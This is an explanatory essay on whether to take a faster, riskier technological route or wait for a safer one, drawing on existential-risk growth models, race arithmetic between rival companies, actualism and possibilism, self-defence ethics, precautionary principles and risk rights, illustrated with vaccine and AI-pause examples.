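The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner build a model around this possibility. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In their simplest version, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. They add it up over all future time to get the cumulative risk, X:

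X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The second integral runs over levels of technology instead of years. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there, since 1/(dA/dt) is the time needed to advance by one unit. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Faster progress reduces the time spent at every level, so it lowers X as long as X is finite.

Suppose a civilisation spends 50 years at a stage where the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, then 50 years at a stage where it is 0.5%, before reaching a stage with almost no risk. Its cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, which gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. If it advances twice as fast, the cumulative risk is 0.15 and the chance is 14%, even though the more dangerous stage begins 25 years earlier. If it stops permanently at the first stage, the annual risk stays low, but a catastrophe is certain sooner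 or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about returning to the world of 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The argument requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero eventually. If the rate falls so slowly that the total hazard over time is infinite, a catastrophe is inevitable at the current pace, but a permanent speed-up can make the total finite and survival possible. If the rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed, and faster progress can't make it more likely but can make it happen sooner. In the example, a civilisation that stopped at the first stage could expect to last about 1,000 years, while one that moved to the second stage and got stuck there could expect to last about 200.

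Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same reasoning in Aschenbrenner's earlier work, where growth may make each year more dangerous but reduce the number of dangerous years.

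In their illustrative simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years with a hazard rate slightly above 0.1%. They chose some of these values for clarity, so the 0.7-point gain illustrates the mechanism but is a poor forecast.

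### Risk from the speed of progress

The result depends on the assumption that danger comes from having technologies, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Danger may instead come from developing technologies, as when researchers run an experiment that nobody fully understands. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. The economist Charles Jones compares that kind of progress to Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, so faster progress brings the danger forward without adding to it.

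To cover both possibilities, they let the hazard rate grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Society spends less time at each level of technology when it advances faster, so the risk at each level is proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1. The table applies this to the example civilisation, which has a 26% chance of catastrophe at its original speed.

| How the annual hazard responds to speed | ζ | Chance of catastrophe at double speed |
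|---|---|---|
| It doesn't change | 0 | 14% |
| It doubles when speed doubles | 1 | 26% |
| It quadruples when speed doubles | 2 | 45% |

Slowing down therefore reduces risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, for example because hurried researchers skip tests. If ζ is 1, slowing down doesn't change the risk, but stopping before a dangerous experiment still avoids the risk of that experiment.

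In the model, a government that responds well to risk can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. With faster progress, more experiments that could go wrong run at the same time, which gives the government a stronger reason to take precautions. A single precaution, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, can also protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates this advantage, because other precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory.

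Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised abstract that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM draws a stronger lesson for executives in *Strategy* (2026), arguing that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. But a positive growth rate may still be lower than the present one. The newsletter also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each equal increase in that rate adds more hazard than the last.

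### Slowing one technology

The model's result about state risk also applies only if everything that affects the risk speeds up or slows down together. Supporters of a safer route usually want to delay only one dangerous technology while work on protection continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this can work, noting that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

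They also give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous, while protective policies and tools improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. The hazard rate at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster growth is worse here because society reaches each level of technology earlier, when its protections are weaker.

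The eventual fall in risk along the Kuznets curve also depends on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who correctly weighs consumption against safety, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that this could happen if people fail to coordinate, or if the values of a transformative AI system become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the danger. Growth lowers risk in the model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the model is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

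In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the hazard of operating a frontier AI model each month from the hazard of advancing to a more capable one. Slowing down adds months of operating hazard and leaves the hazard of advancing unchanged, so delay helps only if safety research reduces these hazards in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, keeping the monthly risk below a chosen ceiling requires about 17 months of work with all computing power devoted to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, more than the 30 that the scenario allows for development. The scenario relies on a forecasting group's judgments because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

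## Does a safer route count if nobody will take it?

The heart patient has worried that the new operation might not be ready in six months, but even a safer route that is ready on time can go unused. A hospital may never pay for the operation, or a rival company may launch a riskier product first. An analyst then has to decide whether to value the safer route by what people could achieve with it or by what they would actually do.

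### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers discuss this choice through the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, devised the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which a graduate student needs comments on a paper before presenting it to an employer. If Procrastinate agrees to comment and does so, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but writes nothing, the student gets no offer. Procrastinate can write the comments, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to.

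Actualists judge an option by what would happen if the person took it, so they think Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Both sides can accept that she is able to agree and write the comments, but they disagree about whether her predictable failure to write them affects what she ought to do.

The hospital board that stops its present heart operation and then fails to pay for the safer one is in the same position. Suppose it has to stop the present operation to free staff for the safer one. It could then fund the safer one, which would be best for its patients, but it would actually spend the money elsewhere. An actualist would advise the board to keep the present operation, while a possibilist would say it ought to stop that operation and fund the safer one.

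Possibilism can therefore lead to the worst outcome. If the board stops the present operation, as possibilists say it ought to, but doesn't fund the new one, its patients get no treatment. Possibilists reply that the board also has a conditional obligation to keep the present operation if it isn't going to fund the new one. They add that good advice can differ from what someone ought to do. In Fred Feldman's example, a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, adults shouldn't tell him to turn right, although he ought to.

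This reply is less convincing when only the chooser could be harmed. Christopher Woodard describes a nervous traveller who would buy a plane ticket and then not board. Buying the ticket seems foolish, no matter how good the trip would have been.

The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. On the simplest version, someone who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today ought to kill the one, even though he could easily kill nobody. A company could use the same reasoning to justify the faster route by citing its own impatience.

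Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but in the passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote, saying yes would no longer lead to nothing, so his obligation to say no would disappear. They also separate an option's value from the choice of which options to compare, a distinction that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) takes up. The board gets one answer if it asks whether to close the operation, and another if it asks whether to close it and fund a replacement. Critics complain that this doesn't tell the board which answer to act on.

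Douglas Portmore takes a position between the two camps in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (2016). He imagines a doctor who can give a patient the proper dose of a drug, a fatal dose or no injection. If she injected him at all, she would give the fatal dose, but only because she is now forming the intention to kill him. It would be strange to conclude that she ought not to inject him, since she could change her mind and give the proper dose. Portmore judges complete courses of action first, then approves any step that belongs to a permissible one. He counts only courses that the person can secure now by forming the right intentions and attitudes.

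How much the safer route counts for the hospital board depends on what the board can commit to today. If it can sign a contract for the new operation at the same meeting, the safer route counts in full, and the board can't use its own reluctance as a reason to discount it. If next year's board will control the money and today's members can't bind it, they should treat the later decision as an event they can try to predict but can't control.

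Critics reply that Portmore's view still excuses people whose bad habits are too firm for any present intention to overcome. Timmerman discusses a hybrid view, in which a practical "ought" allows for a person's failings, so that in this sense a person sometimes ought to act wrongly now to prevent a worse wrong later. An adviser to the board needs that practical answer, and anyone deciding whether to blame the board also needs to know what it could have done.

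### Other people's choices

The same disagreement arises when the choice that matters is someone else's. A decision-maker might only predict what other people will do, as she would predict a hurricane's path. Or she might rely on them to cooperate and do her own part in the best joint plan. Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, argues that she should rely on them only if she can see to it that they do their part. In his example, two people could share a takeaway dinner but hate each other too much to sit down together. The dinner is possible because each could form the intention to stay and eat, but neither can make it happen alone.

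Doing one's part regardless of whether others do theirs can go badly. The philosopher Donald Regan's 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* examines this problem. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that what would be best if everyone played their part is not necessarily best for someone who plays it alone.

A calculation therefore has to specify who is making the decision. A company can launch a product, hold it back, improve it or try to persuade its competitors to wait. A government can license, ban or tax the product, or pay for the safer version. The company has to predict whether a competitor will wait, but the government can partly decide that. A regulator that copies the company's calculation and treats the competitor's launch as inevitable leaves out its own power to prevent that launch.

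Treating everyone else's conduct as fixed can also discourage people from trying to change it. *Doing Our Best* (Hayward, 2023) describes this tension in utilitarian thought. Political reform depends on the cooperation of many others, so an altruist who wants her own efforts to do the most good may give to charity instead. If everyone who favours a reform reasons this way, nobody will work for it.

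### A rival who would take more risk

Suppose a company can develop a technology with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't, a rival may develop it with a 20% risk. A safer route has a 5% risk, but it works only if the rival waits too. Assume for now that every route brings the same benefit, that the delay does no harm, and that the rival stops if the company succeeds first.

Let c be the chance that the safer route will be followed if the company abstains. The risk after abstaining is

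5%·c + 20%·(1 − c) = 20% − 15%·c

This is below 10% only if c is greater than 10/15, or two thirds. At even odds, abstaining leads to a risk of 12.5%, so the company would do better to act. In general, if p is the company's risk, r the rival's and q that of the safer route, with r the highest and q the lowest, abstaining is better when

c > (r − p)/(r − q)

The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is.

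| Rival's risk | Chance of the safer route needed to justify abstaining |
|---|---|
| 10% | Any chance above zero |
| 12% | 29% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 86% |

If the delay does as much harm as another two percentage points of risk, the 67% threshold rises to 77%. If the delay does no harm but the safer route has only an 80% chance of being ready, the rival must be more than 83% likely to wait in the cases where the route does become ready.

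The assumption that the rival will stop matters even more. If both companies go ahead and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, compared with 20% if the rival proceeds alone. Even if the safer route has no chance at all, the company lowers the total risk by going ahead only if its success has more than a 44% chance of stopping the rival.

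### "If we do not, others will"

People have long used this argument to defend actions they would otherwise struggle to justify. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes the British prime minister Tony Blair, who said in 2002 that someone else would supply the arms if Britain did not. The article argues that even moral theories that judge actions by their consequences can't justify this defence. Taliaferro (2017) is less dismissive, suggesting that if an injury is truly inevitable, then who should cause it may be an open question for a utilitarian.

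The table supports part of each view. If the rival is exactly as dangerous as the company, the argument shows at best that going ahead does no extra harm. Any chance that abstaining would lead to the safer route then favors abstaining. To show that going ahead is better, the company also needs evidence that the rival would be more dangerous and that the company's own success would stop the rival. Evidence that a rival exists and has the money and skill to proceed is not enough. An analyst should ask what the rival has built, when it could finish, what precautions it takes and whether it has ever changed course after others did.

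The argument also reduces the credit the company can claim. In discussions of careers, a person's replaceability is how much a job's results would change if the next most likely candidate took it. An EA Forum entry gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't taken the job, another surgeon would have saved many of the same patients, so she makes a difference of fewer than 100 lives. Similarly, a company that says its rival would deliver the technology anyway can't also count the whole benefit as its own. Its contribution is the reduction in risk from 20% to 10%, plus whatever it gains by arriving sooner.

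The claim that nobody will take the safer route can become true because every competitor acts on it. Suppose two companies each put the risk from their own launch at 10%, the risk from the other's launch at 20%, and the risk if both wait at 5%. Each will wait only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to wait. If both estimate that chance at 70%, both wait. If both estimate it at 60%, they both launch, even though the technology is the same, and each can point to the other's launch as proof that it was right.

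The two companies also can't both be right that the other is twice as dangerous. If each company's true risk is 10%, any chance of cooperation would have justified waiting, and they have doubled the risk by misjudging each other. This mistake is easy to make when companies see their own precautions in detail and know little about anyone else's.

Trusting competitors to wait is harder when there are more of them. If the safer route requires everyone to wait and each rival independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that three rivals will all wait is 73%. With four, it falls to 66%, just too low for the company to abstain. A company deciding whether to pause work on advanced AI has to make a similar estimate, usually with much less information.

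### What a binding agreement changes

An agreement can let a company help secure the safer route instead of merely hoping for it. If a treaty or contract makes it 80% likely that the rival will wait, abstaining carries an 8% risk and is better than acting. If the likelihood is only 60%, the risk rises to 11%, so a weak agreement may be worse than none.

The company can protect itself by promising to wait only as long as the rival does. If it can detect a breach early enough to resume work and finish first, a broken agreement leaves it with its original 10% risk instead of the rival's 20%. The agreement is then worth trying if it has any chance of holding, provided that nothing is lost by waiting. If the company catches only half of all breaches in time, the risk after a broken agreement averages 15%, and the agreement is worth trying only if it has more than a 50% chance of holding. Inspection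 therefore gives the company a fallback, just as the heart patient can fall back on the present operation.

Trust alone may not keep companies to an agreement to wait if being first is profitable. Suppose the profit is worth as much to a company as avoiding eight percentage points of risk. Even if the company is certain its rival will wait, going ahead does it a net harm of two points, compared with five for waiting. Each company would then be tempted to break the agreement, and only a penalty worth more than three points would remove the temptation.

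### The theory of second best

A step towards an ideal arrangement isn't always an improvement if others don't take theirs. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions is no longer generally the best policy. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, when two or more conditions are violated, removing one violation may not help, and adding another could be an improvement. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes a river. Breaking it up would normally help consumers by lowering prices, but if nobody can control the pollution, the harm from the extra output may outweigh that benefit.

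In the rival example, the ideal is for both companies to wait. If the rival won't, the careful company comes closer to that ideal by waiting alone, but this raises the risk from 10% to 20%. A country may also raise the risk by banning a technology at home if it can't influence a less careful producer abroad.

An outcome closer to the ideal can be worse, which may seem odd. Schwarz suggests that the oddity may disappear if we describe outcomes by the things that are valuable in themselves, and if more of each is always better. The best achievable outcome may then also be the closest to the ideal. Waiting is valuable only because it prevents deaths. If we measure closeness by expected deaths instead of by how many companies wait, a 10% risk is closer to the ideal of 5% than a 20% risk is.

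Economists usually apply the theory of second best to policies. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues, against the conventional view, that it also affects which moral principles people should put into practice. A principle such as "always take the safer route" may be good when everyone in a group follows it but dangerous for a member who follows it alone.

Under the theory, a company can't presume that waiting alone would help, but it still has to estimate whether it would. This isn't a general excuse to take the faster route. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* is sceptical of how economists use the idea and compares it to filling "imaginary economic boxes". The numbers in the rival example are open to the same suspicion, because a company can reach almost any conclusion by choosing a suitable figure for its rival's recklessness. A government that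 can make both companies wait has less need of that figure, because it can compare 10% with 5% directly.

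## Can it be wrong to take the faster route when its expected benefit is higher?

The calculations so far count a death in an accident and a death during the wait as equally bad, no matter who dies or why. Many moral philosophers disagree. They think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, or that people have rights against those who endanger them. On these views, the option expected to save the most lives can still be wrong.

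A small change to the vaccine example makes the disagreement clearer. As before, the disease kills 100 people a year for 20 years in a country of 10 million, and today's vaccine has a 1% risk of an accident. In this version, however, an accident would kill 10,000 people in a neighbouring country of one million, where nobody catches the disease. A safer vaccine, with a 0.1% risk of the same accident, is certain to be ready in two years.

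| Option | Patients saved | Expected deaths abroad | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster vaccine, now | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Safer vaccine, in two years | 1,800 | 10 | 1,790 |
| No vaccine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faster vaccine saves 200 more patients but adds 90 expected deaths among people who gain nothing from it. The health ministry could avoid those deaths by waiting.

Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes. A consequentialist who counts every life equally would choose the faster vaccine here, because it saves 110 more lives. She needs no separate duty to prefer safer routes, since she compares all the options and considers any option worse than the best wrong. In the original example, where waiting was expected to save 700 more lives, the same comparison made the faster vaccine wrong. She can count wider effects, such as lost trust between the two countries, but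 only as harms to include in the total. Critics object that the ministry is moving danger from its own patients to foreigners who never agreed to bear it, and that no total can reflect this.

### Proportionality and necessity

The ethics of self-defence has a more developed account of avoidable harm. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) lists four conditions that philosophers generally place on defensive force. The defender must face an unjustified threat, and there must be some reason to put his interests ahead of the attacker's. The force must also be proportionate, meaning the threat is serious enough to justify that much harm, and necessary to avert the threat.

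Proportionality compares an option with doing no harm, while necessity compares it with the other available options. If a defender can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg, killing her may be proportionate, but it is unnecessary. These two conditions on moral permission parallel two comparisons of expected value, one with the baseline and one with the best alternative.

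The leg example is easy because both options work equally well. Suppose instead that the defender has a 90% chance of saving himself if he shoots the attacker dead, and a 50% chance if he disarms her, which would break a rib. A rule that always required the less harmful option would make him disarm her even if that gave him only a 10% chance. A rule that allowed the most effective proportionate option would let him kill her just to raise his chance from 85% to 90%. Lazar rejects both rules and counts a harm as unnecessary if a less harmful alternative exists and the extra protection isn't worth the extra harm.

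He illustrates this with units of harm. One option inflicts 10 units and averts 10, and another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second option inflicts five more units to avert only four more, so the defender should reject it.

Lazar weights these units morally. An attacker's interests count for less than the defender's, and a bystander has much stronger protection than an attacker. He gives no general figure for the weights, but the vaccine example shows how they would matter. Let w be the number of patients the ministry must save to justify causing one death among the neighbours. The faster vaccine is proportionate if 2,000 is more than 100w, that is, if w is below 20. It is necessary only if the 200 extra patients it saves outnumber 90w, that is, if w is below about 2.2. Someone who sets w at 5 should therefore accept the faster vaccine if it is the only one, but reject it if the safer one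 is two years away. The consequentialist sets w at 1 and accepts it in both cases.

More generally, if D people would die during the wait and an accident would kill K bystanders, the faster route passes the test when

p − q < D / (wK)

Here p and q are the accident risks of the faster and the safer route. The ministry could accept up to two percentage points of extra risk if w is 1, but only 0.4 if w is 5. The vaccines differ by 0.9 points, so the extra risk is acceptable if w is 1 but not if it is 5.

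### How much must people give up to spare others?

Nobody can measure the weight w, and Lazar concedes that unscrupulous people could choose weights to suit themselves. He still prefers open argument about the weights to a fixed rule, because every fixed rule he considers gives absurd results in some cases.

One rule Lazar criticizes is Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the article requires commanders to attack the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar imagines twenty elite enemy fighters hiding in a block of flats with fifty civilians. Artillery would probably kill all the fighters and many of the civilians. Snipers would spare the civilians, but a few fighters would probably escape. On Lazar's reading, if those escapes make the military advantages dissimilar, the rule permits artillery as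 long as the civilian deaths are proportionate. He thinks the commander should use the snipers and accept a somewhat smaller success.

He says the same about a defender whose attacker will use a bystander as a human shield if the defender shoots. The defender should accept some additional risk to himself to spare her. By this reasoning, it is relevant that the safer vaccine saves fewer patients, but the ministry also has to show that the difference is large enough to justify the danger to the neighbours.

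The neighbours haven't attacked anyone, though, and a disease is not an unjustified attacker, so the ministry would have to defend the faster vaccine as the lesser evil, not as self-defence. Lazar thinks a harm probably has to be necessary to count as a lesser evil too. He also expects such defences to rarely succeed, since the people harmed have done nothing to lose their protection.

A necessity condition can be too demanding if it counts every alternative that might exist. Statman (2011), in *Can wars be fought justly?*, argues that most fighting would be unjust if every killing in war had to meet the condition. Lazar limits the problem by counting only what a reasonable person could know. In his example, a defender shoots an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under the defender's desk would have raised a barrier between them. The shooting was necessary on the evidence he had.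 By the same reasoning, a safer vaccine that the ministry had no way of discovering would not make it wrong to use the faster one. Lazar leaves open what counts as available evidence. This matters here because a ministry that never asks about alternatives will have little evidence of them.

Lazar's article also bears on rivals who each say that the other will go ahead anyway. In his example, three people each face an attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without any deaths. If each reasonably expects the others to shoot, each may have to shoot. Lazar argues that they can still have acted wrongly as a group, and that members of such a group have a duty to coordinate. His argument applies most clearly to bodies that act together, such as armies. Two competing companies are closer to strangers, who in his view have a weaker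 duty to coordinate.

### Is doing nothing better than taking the faster route?

Someone who criticises the faster vaccine may seem committed to saying that having no vaccine would be better. Joe Horton (2017) found a similar puzzle in cases of rescue and called it the all or nothing problem. Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) presents a version in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, lose your arms saving one child, or lose your arms saving both.

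Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Horton adds the principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. Together, these claims imply that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one, which is hard to believe.

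A vaccine company could be in the same position. Suppose it is morally allowed to make no vaccine because developing one is ruinously expensive, but the safer vaccine would cost it no more than the faster one. If making the faster vaccine is wrong, Horton's principle implies that the company ought to make no vaccine rather than the faster one, even though the faster one would save a net 1,900 lives.

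Horton's solution is that willingness to make the sacrifice removes the excuse for doing nothing. If you would give your arms to save one child, you ought to save both, and if you won't save both, you ought to save one. Pummer objects that, on this view, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others could go beyond the call of duty, since anyone willing to make it would already be required to. The view also implies that a person who is entirely unwilling to help has less demanding duties than someone who is willing but in the end keeps his arms.

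Pummer rejects the linking principle instead, as does Edward, in *Farewell to arms?* Pummer imagines that you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into red-hot coals. A second button would do the same to you and save the same hundred children, but would also save another child's foot. Pressing the first button is wrong. But it would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred die. Pummer concludes that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you may do either the next best thing or nothing.

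This allows a critic to say that the company ought to make the safer vaccine if it makes any, without implying that making none would be better than making the faster one. But the comparison with rescue is limited, because saving one child endangers nobody and the faster vaccine endangers a million neighbours. The faster vaccine is an acceptable second choice only if its risk is proportionate. If w is 5, the risk is proportionate, because 100 expected deaths count as 500 against 2,000 patients saved. If w is 30, they count as 3,000, and the company should make no vaccine if it won't make the safer one.

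### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The necessity test needs at least a rough estimate of the risks, and precautionary principles are for cases where there isn't one. The best-known statement, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in the United States, puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity and requires them to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Some laws contain a similar test.

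Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends a more exact version based on the work of John Rawls. It uses the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case. Because maximin can be absurdly cautious, Gardiner applies it only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
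- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The dangers are realistic.

Suppose nobody knew how likely either vaccine was to cause an accident. The worst case would be 10,000 deaths with the faster vaccine, 10,200 with the safer one (because 200 patients also die waiting) and 2,000 with no vaccine. Maximin on its own would therefore rule out both vaccines, even if the safer one were a thousand times less likely to cause an accident. Gardiner's conditions prevent this because the lives of the 2,000 patients are not a minor gain.

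Some economists prefer a rule called minimax regret, which counts missed benefits. It compares how far each option could, at worst, fall short of what another choice would have achieved, and selects the option with the smallest shortfall. In the vaccine example, it also selects no vaccine, which could fall short by at most 2,000 lives, compared with 9,800 for the faster vaccine and 10,200 for the safer one.

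The answer changes if the safer vaccine can't cause an accident. Its worst case is then the 200 deaths during the wait, so maximin selects it. Gardiner's principle is most convincing in a case like this, where a safer route guarantees most of the benefit and the faster route could be disastrous. It is still debatable whether his second condition holds, because it requires treating the 200 lives as a relatively small gain.

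Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. The faster vaccine endangers the neighbours and waiting endangers the patients, so the ministry cannot use the principle to choose between them. Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to avoid a small chance of complete disaster, as it does to buy insurance. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he allows that the principle might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

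Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong principle neither requires removing all risk nor ignores trade-offs. It shifts the burden of proof, which makes firms study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. Other defenders apply precaution only to possible catastrophes. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) says this approach is gaining support.

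Sunstein's objection works against a rule that tests each option separately and rejects any that could cause harm. It is much weaker against a rule that compares options, because one danger may be far greater than the others. But comparing options also means weighing the deaths from waiting.

### Fair exchanges of risk

None of these rules requires the ministry to ask what the neighbours get in return. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes this question central. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 10 if he releases the gas and 0.9 if he sends the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse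 to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

A right never to face any risk from others would be impossible to respect. It would forbid driving, for example. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder also considers its consequences entirely implausible. Hansson therefore allows other considerations to override the right and looks for the conditions under which they do.

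Hansson rejects the usual rule that a risk is acceptable if the total benefit outweighs it, because that rule lets one person be put at risk for another's benefit. Requiring the benefit to the person at risk to outweigh her own risk would be too strict. It would forbid a stranger from driving near her, since his driving does nothing for her. But if everyone may drive, each person accepts a risk from the others and gets the use of a car. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. Someone who lives near one factory may use the products of a second, whose neighbours use the products of the first. Such a system could still leave one class with nearly all the danger and only a slight advantage over having no system at all. His final rule is therefore that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

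The faster vaccine fails this test if it is a one-off, because the neighbours get nothing from it. It might pass if they also ran vaccine programmes that protected the larger country and put its people at similar risk. But the rule, as worded, doesn't require risks to be unavoidable. Two countries could impose equally large risks on each other even when both had safer vaccines on the way. To exclude that, Hansson's rule must also require that risks be necessary, or "equitable" must be read as forbidding needless risks.

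### Comparing complaints one person at a time

Contractualists think an act is right if it follows rules that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Many of them compare people's complaints individually instead of adding them up, so many small complaints can't outweigh a serious one.

Suppose nobody knows who will catch the disease. Waiting two years then adds 2 in 100,000 to each citizen's chance of dying, while the faster vaccine adds 9 in 100,000 to each neighbour's. The neighbour has the stronger complaint, so the ministry should wait, even though waiting leads to more deaths in total.

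Now suppose doctors already know which 200 patients will die in the next two years. Each faces near-certain death if the ministry waits, and could object that nobody in the neighbouring country faces a danger nearly as large. The same method now favours the faster vaccine.

The strongest moral case against waiting is that the people who die during a delay are often identifiable patients who did nothing to deserve their illness. In the vaccine example, they could be saved today. Telling them that the safer vaccine respects people's rights amounts to asking them to die so that someone else's risk is slightly lower.

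It is less clear that identifying the victims should make such a difference. Hansson points out that societies pay far more to rescue known people, such as trapped miners, than to prevent the same number of deaths among unidentified people. He finds this hard to defend because the suffering is the same. In the vaccine example, a blood test that identified the 200 patients would reverse the ministry's decision without changing how many people die. Some contractualists avoid this problem by judging complaints by how things turn out. A neighbour killed in an accident then has as strong a complaint as a patient who dies waiting, but these contractualists have to decide how much to discount the neighbour's complaint because the accident was unlikely.

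Requiring consent doesn't resolve the question either, although the mathematician Olle Häggström demands it for superintelligence. Hansson notes that if everyone had to agree to every risk, each person could veto everyone else's car or coal fire. We could instead ask what people would agree to in a fair initial situation, but their attitudes to risk may differ. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 11 million people in the two countries would choose the faster vaccine to maximise her chance of surviving. A person who cared most about avoiding a disaster might refuse it.

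### Does delaying a cure harm the people who need it?

Many people think that the ministry would kill the neighbours but only fail to save the patients. If so, w is above 1. Readers of Bostrom's paper on superintelligence debated this on an online forum in 2026. One wrote that pausing AI development would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He argued that if someone prevents a cure from being developed and he then dies of cancer, that person has harmed him, even if others call it a forgone benefit.

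Another reader replied that people sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure, or an agency that refused her a grant. The first reader answered that pausing AI by law is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop him from saving a patient. The second agreed that the surgeon's patient is harmed, but said that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist and not the people she might have helped. He later conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but objected to blaming regulators for it, because harmful policies have to meet a higher standard than policies that fail to prevent harm. He suggested calling the deaths a "cost" of regulation, which is Bostrom's word.

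Both sides therefore agree that the deaths count but disagree about how much. In the vaccine example, the ministry should wait only if causing a death is more than about 2.2 times as bad as failing to prevent one.

The analogies fit different kinds of delay. The surgeon has a treatment ready and a patient who is counting on it. Banning a finished vaccine that patients want is similar, so it is fair to say that the ban harms them. The scientist has no cure yet, and nobody is entitled to her future work. Slowing research that might lead to cures is more like her retirement, though a legal ban is harder to defend than a personal choice because it forcibly stops other people from helping. Whether the victims could sue is weak evidence in either case, since lawsuits depend on proof and local law as well as morality.

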